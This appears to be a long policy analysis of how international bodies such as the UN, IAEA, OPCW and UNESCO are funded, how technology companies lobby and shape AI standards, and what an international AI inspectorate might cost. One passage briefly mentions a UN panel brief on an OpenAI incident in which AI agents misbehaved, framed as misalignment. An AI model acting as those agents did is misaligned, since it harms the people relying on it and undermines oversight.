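A rough calculation for the United States shows how much room that is. The UN counts peacekeeping dues as well as regular ones:

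Regular dues: $767 million a year

Peacekeeping dues: 27% × $5.1 billion ≈ $1.38 billion a year

Two years of both: 2 × $2.14 billion ≈ $4.3 billion

The United States owed about $5.0 billion before its September payment and $4.2 billion afterwards. The real debt limit for keeping its vote is probably higher, because the budgets of earlier years were larger and dues for the current year do not count immediately. Still, the payment kept the US debt within the range that allows it to vote. That may have been the purpose, but the United States has also tended to pay in autumn since the 1980s, because its budget year begins in October. This helps explain why UN bodies often run short of money in late summer.

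The American government has openly used arrears to change the rules. In 1985 Congress threatened to withhold part of the country's UN dues unless large payers got more say over the budget. The General Assembly agreed the next year to seek consensus on budgets, which in practice gave the United States a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million towards old debts in return for reforms, and in December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share of the budget that any member pays from 25 to 22 per cent. *Nuclear watchdog short of cash* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2007) cites a State Department official as saying that the IAEA was the one exception to the American limit of 22 per cent, and reports that Washington owed a third of the €35 million that the agency was waiting for.

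Poor members have no such leverage, and the IAEA has some over them. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) explains that since 1997 the agency has taken "due account" of whether a country pays its share of the fund for aid projects when deciding which projects to support. This gives a country that wants a radiotherapy clinic a reason to pay. The United States does not receive such aid, so the policy does not affect it.

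A White House memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. The list includes the UN climate treaty and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the ITU. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Many of the 66 are small, so less money is involved than one might expect from the number of organisations.

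In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) noted that the State Department had identified two of the inspectorates as directly advancing American security. Washington had not decided to leave them, but it was reportedly limiting their funding. For a secretariat, this can be worse than a member's exit. After an exit, the remaining members can divide the bill again and plan for a smaller budget, but a member in arrears keeps its share of the bill, and the secretariat has to guess whether it will pay.

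### UNESCO after 2011

UNESCO is the best case for studying the long-run effects of a funding cut, because it lost the money for a reason unrelated to its performance. In October 2011 its members admitted Palestine. American laws from the 1990s barred the government from funding any UN body that did so, and UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its budget almost immediately.

The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 but still did not pay its dues, because the administration could not do so without a change in the law. UNESCO's members approved a budget of $653 million for 2014–2015 but a spending plan of $507 million, 22 per cent less. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. An emergency fund raised tens of millions of dollars, including gifts from Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

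The United States formally left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It came back in 2023 owing more than $600 million, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's head at the time, said voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and the American share of total resources had fallen to 8 per cent. She did not plan any layoffs.

UNESCO remained relevant while it had less money. In November 2021, when the United States was not a member, UNESCO's members adopted the first global standard on the ethics of AI. American officials later gave China's influence over such standards as a reason to return. In the view of those officials, the United States had lost more influence by being absent than it had gained by withholding money.

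This is encouraging for bodies that write standards, but much less so for inspectorates. A recommendation on ethics needs meetings, drafts and a small staff. UNESCO could also turn to donors interested in schools or old monuments, which is less risky than an inspectorate accepting gifts. And UNESCO had several years to adjust, while the OPCW had to plan around a munitions programme already under way.

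### The payers' case and the reply

Governments that withhold money have a serious argument that small payers have too much say in choosing the work. A UN member paying the minimum rate contributes about $34,500 a year to the regular budget and the United States owes $767 million, but each has one vote. Small payers can add new tasks at almost no cost, and once a programme exists, the staff who run it and the countries that benefit will defend it. A budget freeze forces them to choose between programmes without anyone having to win an argument about each one.

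Some of the waste is real. Navarro, who criticises the arrears, accepts that the UN has duplicate mandates and a sprawling bureaucracy. Under pressure, the UN has combined its payroll operations and moved some work to cheaper cities, which it could have done years earlier. The IAEA has also found savings, including in staff benefits.

The savings can be smaller than claimed. Navarro reports that the American mission to the UN claimed the 2026 budget saves the United States $570 million in dues. That figure is hard to reconcile with the budget, because a cut of $260 million across all members would save a country that pays 22 per cent about $57 million.

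The argument about unwanted mandates is also weaker for inspectorates than for the UN as a whole. The IAEA's large payers help to set its budget and usually want more inspections. Its workload rises because countries build reactors and store more spent fuel, which the Director General cannot refuse to inspect. Carlson and Tilemann object to zero budget growth mainly because it treats inspectorates like any other body, and they would let budgets vary with each agency's work.

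Arrears are harder to defend than a freeze. Members vote for a freeze in advance and can be held to it. A government that objects to particular spending can name it, withhold that amount and negotiate, as Navarro suggests. If it withholds money without saying what it objects to, the secretariat cuts whatever it can stop quickly, which may be work that government values. The UN had a year and a half to prepare for losing about 3,000 posts and managed it with fairly little disruption, while the OPCW's members heard about the December pause eight days before it was due to start.

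## What studies of corporate influence on rules show

Companies influence rules by lobbying officials, sending engineers to committees, lending staff to national delegations and paying for research. Unlike governments, they owe no assessed contributions, so they cannot weaken an inspectorate by withholding them. Researchers can count most of this activity, but showing that it changed a rule is much harder, because officials may have wanted the change anyway.

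### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Researchers studying lobbying in Brussels rely on the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare their own spending. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers only those that declare at least €1 million a year. The 23 technology companies and associations among them declare €73 million, 58 per cent more than in 2020 and not far below the OPCW's annual budget. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports a count of €151 million for the whole digital industry.

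US federal law requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up the reports of 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company in the third quarter of 2026. For AI alone, Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives the fees that lobbying firms earned from all clients.

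| Place | Period | Who spent it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | One year, declared by May 2026 | 23 biggest technology lobbies | €73 million |
| Brussels | One year, published in October 2025 | Whole digital industry | €151 million |
| Washington | January to June 2026 | 11 companies and their associations | $41.8 million |
| Washington | July to September 2026 | Meta | $5.9 million |
| Washington | 2025 | All clients of lobbying firms, for AI work | Almost $130 million |

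The digital industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had about 125 staff that year. Many of the lobbyists worked on digital laws outside the office's remit. In Washington, six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for 111 of them.

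These figures are inexact. LobbyControl, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, suspects some large groups of declaring too little, but it also found at least 16 declarations that seemed implausibly high. American totals depend on how researchers add up the reports. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbying firms. Adding those firms' reports would therefore count some money twice, which may account for the difference.

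Either way, lobbying costs these companies very little. Nvidia spent $1.25 million on it in the second quarter of 2026, which equals about 85 seconds of revenue at the rate of the quarter it reported that November.

### What the money buys

American lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on but not the position it took. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A Project On Government Oversight article notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight, though it also quotes the head of a campaign group as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A rise in total spending may therefore include companies lobbying against each other.

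Political scientists have tried to measure influence by comparing what each side wanted with what it got. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for up to four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often, and on most issues policy did not change. The researchers point out that these findings may understate the influence of money, because existing policy may already reflect the advantages of the rich.

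*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, examined 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business groups did worse on average than citizen groups. The European Commission mostly proposed new rules, which business groups opposed and citizen groups supported, so citizen groups had the Commission on their side.

That pattern may not hold today. The Commission has been proposing to loosen digital rules since 2025, so technology companies are now on the side of change. They also get more of its time. In 2025, 40 per cent of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners' advisers were with companies, 29 per cent with business associations and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations, down from 22 per cent under the previous Commission, according to figures from the news service Table.media cited by LobbyControl. These figures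 measure access rather than influence, and a Commission that already wants lighter rules would probably invite more companies anyway.

### Committees that write technical standards

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. European standards are meant to explain in technical detail how to meet those duties. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the people who write the standard have a good deal of power.

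A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes these AI standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

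The count shows who is present but not who prevailed. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and a consultant may work for a company or a public authority. People who do not belong to their national standards organisation can also comment on drafts during a public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a confederation of European trade unions. But commenting takes time and technical knowledge, and a company can pay an engineer to do it.

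The campaigners also complained that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. An official reply, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), cited a mandatory code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of every meeting, but such a code does not tell outsiders who attended. *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission oversees the standards process.

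The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape the content of standards to suit themselves. They want the European Commission to preside over standards that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make officials more accountable for the result, but they would still need a source of engineering knowledge.

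The best evidence on who influences global standards comes from Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their influence on international standards. For product standards, which ISO and IEC set, European companies reported more success than American ones. Most European countries have a single national standards body that passes information to companies and sends their proposals to the international organisations. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its companies often learned of a proposal too late to change it.

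In financial reporting, the positions were reversed. The United States has one dominant body for accounting standards, and American companies did better than those from countries with less centralised systems. American companies were rich in both cases, so wealth alone cannot explain the difference. Büthe and Mattli conclude that companies need early information and effective representation as well as money and technical expertise.

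Companies reported their own influence in these surveys, and some may have misjudged it. The surveys also compare companies only with each other, so we can learn little from them about how consumers or workers fare against companies. They do suggest that a government can strengthen its position in AI standards fairly cheaply by organising its experts early.

At the ITU, member companies can submit proposals themselves. In 2019 the *Financial Times* used leaked documents to show that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Documents like these are better evidence than a membership list because they link a company to a particular text. To show influence, a researcher would also have to compare the proposal with the adopted standard.

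### Company staff in national delegations

Only governments vote at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, but they choose their own delegates. For *Corporate capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017), the research group InfluenceMap checked the list of delegates at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee and found that 31 per cent of the countries present had business representatives in their delegations. *The New York Times* estimated in 2021 that about one delegate in four came from industry.

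Such people may only advise on engines or fuel, so their number alone does not show that they changed a country's position. The Marshall Islands offers better evidence. A company in Virginia runs the country's ship registry, one of the largest in the world, and its staff long represented the country at the IMO. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London himself to demand a limit on ships' emissions, because rising seas threaten the islands. After he took over, the country became a leading supporter of stricter climate rules for shipping, although the coming Paris climate summit would have given him a reason to speak out anyway.

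Governments can also overrule an industry that wants regulation. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for their emissions. The main shipowners' association had supported the charge, although some shipowners opposed it. The United States had threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that backed it.

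### Who supplies the expertise

AI companies employ many of the people a regulator would want to consult. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010.

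University researchers often depend on the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

Neither study tests whether the money changed what researchers concluded, but there is better evidence on this in medicine. In a 2017 review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than those without. AI research may have a similar bias, but it has fewer standardised trials to compare. Funding can also affect which questions people study. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on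 Foreign Relations, says industry money steers research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society.

The UN's AI panel was meant to help correct this. Governments negotiating it disagreed about how much say they should have, but they widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. Yet the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists four people, out of 40, whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A broader count of six would include a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. The limit of two members per employer does not cap the industry's total.

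Six members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest, but they could have more influence on a chapter about their own field, particularly if the other authors lack access to the latest models. Governments may also threaten the panel's independence. Digital Watch reports in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

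### The dispute over the panel's independence

In its preliminary report in July 2026, the panel named its donors as three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had published neither the amounts donated nor its members' declarations of interest, but added that this "is not evidence of capture".

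On 25 September, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The United Nations' *FAQ*, which predates this dispute, gives a general answer to doubts about independence. It says that members must disclose their interests and that the UN does not control the panel.

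A person with a conflict of interest has a reason to favour someone but may not act on it, so acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting bias. But the UN's answer is incomplete, because disclosure to the UN does not let readers judge a conflict for themselves. The European Medicines Agency has gone further by publishing its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel has also gone further, because although it keeps declarations confidential, a standing committee reviews them.

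The panel's publications offer mixed evidence of corporate influence. Its first brief was about an embarrassing incident at OpenAI, which would be a strange choice for a panel trying to protect that company. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), three of the Umeå researchers argue that the brief nonetheless helped the industry by treating corporate negligence as a technical problem with the model. The brief did attribute the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and discussed making companies pay for harm. The critics think it gave these points too little weight, but many AI safety researchers without ties to OpenAI would also have focused on the agents' behaviour.

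The ITU has involved executives more openly. Common Dreams reported that the chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is clearly not a panel of independent scientists, so readers can discount its advice accordingly.

### An EU code from draft to final text

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

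The last row of the table concerns a different part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission later proposed to postpone them in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What changed | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of the most capable models | No mandatory testing | The duty stayed, with two exceptions | Safety researchers wanted strict testing |
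| Risks that companies must assess | A shorter list | Discrimination moved to an optional list, then partly returned | The drafters' reading of the law, protests from civil society |
| Start of the duties for high-risk systems | A two-year pause | The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months | Late standards, worries about Europe's economy, the US government |

Google and the trade association CCIA objected to mandatory outside testing, but the final code kept the requirement. A company must let independent evaluators test a model that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception may matter because few organisations can test such models.

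Companies did better, at least for a time, on the list of risks. The third draft made it optional to assess large-scale discrimination, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining that the draft did not protect access to reliable information. The final text requires companies to always assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafters also had a legal reason to keep the list short, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler programs can discriminate.

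The US government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft code. The Commission published the code anyway, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, which suggests it had not got the text it wanted.

Companies had a clearer success with the timetable for high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. It did not change the start date for general-purpose models, and it proposed giving its own AI Office more supervisory power. Those choices are hard to explain as concessions to the largest AI companies.

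The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with lobbying papers article by article and found that it closely followed the industry's demands, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). LobbyControl also reports that 114 of the 138 people at five preparatory workshops came from companies and nine from civil society organisations.

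Matching text is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but two parties can use the same wording because they share a source. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had already singled out the AI Act for simplification in his 2024 report on Europe's economy. The standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The standards committee has many members from industry, but nobody has shown that they deliberately slowed its work.

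American pressure is even harder to separate from lobbying, because companies asked for it. In February 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said the company would turn to President Trump when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged American senators to oppose EU digital laws. If the Commission then gave way to Washington, Meta had some of the influence, but the American government also had its own reasons to defend a major export industry. Companies probably helped lengthen the delay or broaden the package, though the evidence cannot show by how much.

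### Fines and small regulators

Large technology companies also lose to regulators, sometimes very small ones. In July 2023 Norway's data protection authority, which has fewer than 100 staff, banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them without their consent. Meta did not comply at first, so the authority fined it one million kroner (about €90,000) a day. The fine was trivial for Meta, but in October a board of European regulators extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta soon offered users a choice between paying for a version without advertising and consenting to targeted advertising.

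Regulators doubted that this was a free choice. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over it under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits the power of the largest online platforms. The fine was about 20 times Meta's declared annual spending on lobbying in Brussels, but only slightly more than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans advertising that uses less personal data, starting in January 2026. Reaching that point took two and a half years and involved several regulators.

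Italy's privacy authority, with fewer than 200 staff, got faster results from OpenAI. In March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Neither authority could have outspent its opponent in a long dispute. They succeeded because they could order a company to stop a profitable activity immediately, leaving the company to contest the order afterwards. The Norwegian authority also had the support of other European regulators. Regulators acting together can also correct a lenient member. In 2023 Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters there, did not propose a fine for Meta's illegal transfers of data to the United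 States. The other regulators insisted on one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

The Commission has imposed larger penalties, including €2.95 billion on Google in September 2025 over its advertising technology. It did so even though President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But legal power and a large staff are of limited use if political leaders hesitate to use them. LobbyControl reports that in March 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen stepped in to postpone another fine on Google, of €1 billion, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

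### When companies help to write the rules

Excluding companies would also be risky, because regulators could write rules that nobody can follow or tests that miss the real danger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an industry advisory council for the panel and a second council for civil society. It also recommended allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would let the panel use what companies know, but even with that limit, three engineers from leading developers could dominate a small group if nobody else in it understood the systems.

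The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of industry involvement that strengthened an international body. During the negotiations, American chemical companies helped work out how inspections could function in a commercial plant, and some hosted trial inspections. Their trade association then lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

The companies had their own reasons to help. They wanted to protect trade secrets during inspections. They also risked losing business, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty.

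## What an international AI body would cost and who could pay

No international body inspects AI companies yet. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make rules. Some governments and companies want a stronger body. Its cost would depend mainly on whether governments asked it to write reports, check compliance or do its own research.

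### What the UN already has

The Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN General Assembly requires only one document from each session, a summary by the two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second session, due in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments on priorities for international AI governance.

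The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works fast by UN standards. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished their preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Membership is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*.

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". It also encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, provided their contributions are made public. In February 2026 a journalist asked António Guterres how a UN with no money could do this. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific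 Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). By July the panel had four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The preliminary report names 21 people in the panel's secretariat. Nine, including the coordinator, come from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and two of those handle fundraising and logistics. Three editors come from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. The editors answer to the panel on the content of its reports, which gives the experts some protection from the UN offices that employ the staff.

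Governments had not wanted the digital office to run the secretariat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN bodies working on AI compete for shrinking donor funds and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates. Member states therefore hoped to draw on staff from across the UN system, but the digital office ended up coordinating the work and supplying the largest group of staff.

The panel has not published a budget, so these figures are rough estimates. If all 21 staff worked for it full-time at $200,000 a year each, they would cost $4.2 million a year. If the 40 experts gave a quarter of their time, their unpaid work would be worth another $2 million at the same rate. The true cost is probably lower, because many of the staff have other duties in their own agencies.

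The United States let the Assembly create the panel without a vote in 2025 but voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The appointments passed 117 to two, with Paraguay casting the other vote against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel has no authority over anyone, so her objection makes more sense as a warning about stronger bodies that might follow.

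### Estimates from 20 existing budgets

Curl estimated the cost of a stronger body from what governments already pay for similar work. He sorted the annual budgets of 20 international organisations into six groups by function, and used each group as a guide to the cost of an AI body with the same function.

| Function | Estimated cost per year | Obstacles that Curl sees besides money |
|---|---|---|
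| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | AI's future is hard to predict |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | States do not want to give up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | Many developers, and a few states that control the hardware |
| Managing system-wide risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Each sector needs its own expertise |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outbid governments for chips and staff |
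| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion | Trade secrets, poor internet access |

The highest estimate in each row is ten times the lowest, so the estimates are too imprecise for drawing up a budget, but they are still useful for comparing functions. Even the cheapest joint research body would cost twice as much as the most expensive inspectorate. Some proposals that Curl mentions would cost more than $100 billion in total, and a government unwilling to spend that much might still be able to afford an inspectorate.

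Even with more data, this method could underestimate costs, because a budget records what members agreed to pay, which may be less than the work requires. The IAEA's regular budget, about $485 million, is close to the top of Curl's range for enforcement, but its members have held that budget down for decades. An AI body modelled on it could be short of money too. On the other hand, the IAEA spends less than two-fifths of its regular budget on verification, and an AI inspectorate would not have to manage radiotherapy projects.

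Curl expects the scientific function of an AI body to cost more than the UN's climate panel, which has a budget of $10 million. Climate reports come out every five to seven years, but AI reports need updating much more often, and he doubts that experts would do that much work unpaid. Experts on the UN's AI panel have so far worked unpaid, but they are less than a year into their three-year terms.

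### What it might cost to inspect data centres

Suppose governments let an AI body visit 500 large AI data centres four times a year. At the IAEA's average of about €57,000 for each activity in the field, the yearly cost would be:

500 × 4 × €57,000 = €114 million, or about $125 million

That is more than the OPCW's entire budget and two-thirds of what the IAEA's regular budget provides for verification. The IAEA's regular inspectors average about 11 activities a year each, so 2,000 visits would need about 180 inspectors. Recent IAEA training courses have had 11 people each. Even with two such courses a year, an AI body would need about eight years to train them.

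All three inputs are guesses, and the total changes in proportion to each of them:

| Assumption | Data centres | Visits a year to each | Cost per visit | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 4 | €57,000 | €114 million |
| Only the largest sites | 100 | 4 | €57,000 | €23 million |
| Many smaller sites as well | 2,000 | 4 | €57,000 | €456 million |
| One visit a year | 500 | 1 | €57,000 | €29 million |
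| Monthly visits | 500 | 12 | €57,000 | €342 million |
| Remote monitoring does most of the work | 500 | 4 | €20,000 | €40 million |
| Costly experts and equipment | 500 | 4 | €200,000 | €400 million |

Inspectors could cut the cost to about €60 million, roughly half the starting figure, by visiting the 50 most important data centres every month and the other 450 once a year, a total of 1,050 visits.

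AI inspections could be cheaper than nuclear ones. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. The sites are also concentrated in fewer countries. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, whereas the IAEA applies safeguards in 190 states. Inspectors would not need laboratories for radioactive samples, and computers can record their own activity, which makes monitoring them easier to automate than monitoring spent nuclear fuel in a storage pond.

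A can of plutonium still holds the same plutonium a week after an inspector leaves, but a computer can switch to another job in a second. Inspecting computers would therefore reveal little about what they did last month unless the inspectors had records they could trust. Inspectors would also have to protect companies' secrets, and the military's if it rented the same computers.

Staff pay could also change the cost a lot. Salaries and benefits take about 74 per cent of the IAEA's running costs. If staff took the same share of an AI body's costs, and competition from AI companies then doubled their pay, a visit would cost about €99,000 and the yearly total would be €198 million.

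These figures exclude testing the models, which may matter more than visiting buildings. If the British AI institute's $132 million covers a single year, a body that both tested models and visited buildings on a similar scale would need about $257 million a year. It would also have to buy equipment before its first inspection. The IAEA safeguards department's equipment cost more than €259 million, over twice the yearly cost of the 2,000 visits.

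### Five ways to raise $125 million

The table applies five funding methods to the inspection budget of $125 million. The levy would be 0.03 per cent of Nvidia's annual sales, taken as four times its sales in the quarter it reported in November 2026.

| Method | What it could raise | If the United States refuses | How someone could gain too much influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues by national income | $125 million | The body loses 22 per cent | Large payers bargain over the budget |
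| Dues by computing power | $125 million | The body loses 75 per cent | One state can close the body |
| Audit fees | $9 million | Most fees from American companies disappear | Companies press for lighter audits |
| Levy on computing investment | $139 million | Almost all of it disappears | The body has a stake in the industry's growth |
| Staff on loan from national institutes | About 100 people | American experts go home | Staff stay loyal to their own governments |

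Dues based on national income are the easiest funding to replace if a member stops paying. Under the UN's ceiling of 22 per cent for any one member, the American share would be $27.5 million. If the United States did not pay, the other members could cover the loss by each paying 28 per cent more. They might well refuse, but the sums are small for most governments.

Curl would rather link dues to what each member gains from the body, as the shipping and trade organisations do. For AI, dues could be based on each country's share of computing power. By the UN panel's figures, the United States would then owe $94 million, China $19 million and everyone else about $12 million together. This seems fair, because the countries with the most data centres would require most of the inspection work. But if the United States joined and then stopped paying, the other members' dues would have to quadruple.

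If the United States never joined, an international AI body would lose three-quarters of its income. It would also have three-quarters less inspection work, assuming data centres are spread across countries in roughly the same way as computing power. The body could therefore still balance its books, but it could not inspect most of the data centres that governments had created it to monitor.

Basing dues on computing power would also cause arguments about measurement. A government would have a reason to declare fewer chips than it has, and the inspectors' count would affect its bill as well as its reputation. Members would have to decide who pays when an American company runs a data centre in another country.

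Audit fees would raise much less. Curl suggests that member states could require the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) to pay for an audit:

45 × $200,000 = $9 million

He rounds this to $10 million. Either figure is less than a tenth of the inspection budget. To cover the whole budget, each company would have to pay about $2.8 million, somewhat more than publicly traded companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This would be a negligible expense for the largest developers, but a flat fee could hurt a small one, so a fee that rose with computing power would be better.

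An inspectorate can stay independent of the companies that pay its fees if the law sets the fees and a company cannot withhold payment or choose a friendlier auditor. The American nuclear regulator works this way. An AI body would need similar laws in many countries, including the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If those two governments did not cooperate, others could require an audit before a company sold a model in their markets, but this would not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

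A levy on computing investment looks like the best option in theory. A tiny rate would raise enough, and the income would grow with the number of data centres to inspect, although it would fall in a slump. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds already use a similar system, collecting contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. The United States never joined and has its own fund. It also threatened tariffs against supporters of the charge on shipping emissions, and governments then postponed the charge. A levy that depended on sales by an American chip designer would probably meet at least as much resistance.

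Borrowing staff would avoid most of these arguments about money. Ten governments and government bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If each lent ten people, the body would have 100 experts, a contribution worth about $20 million a year at $200,000 each. But a government could recall its staff at any time, and China, which was not a founder, would have little reason to trust a team employed by its rivals.

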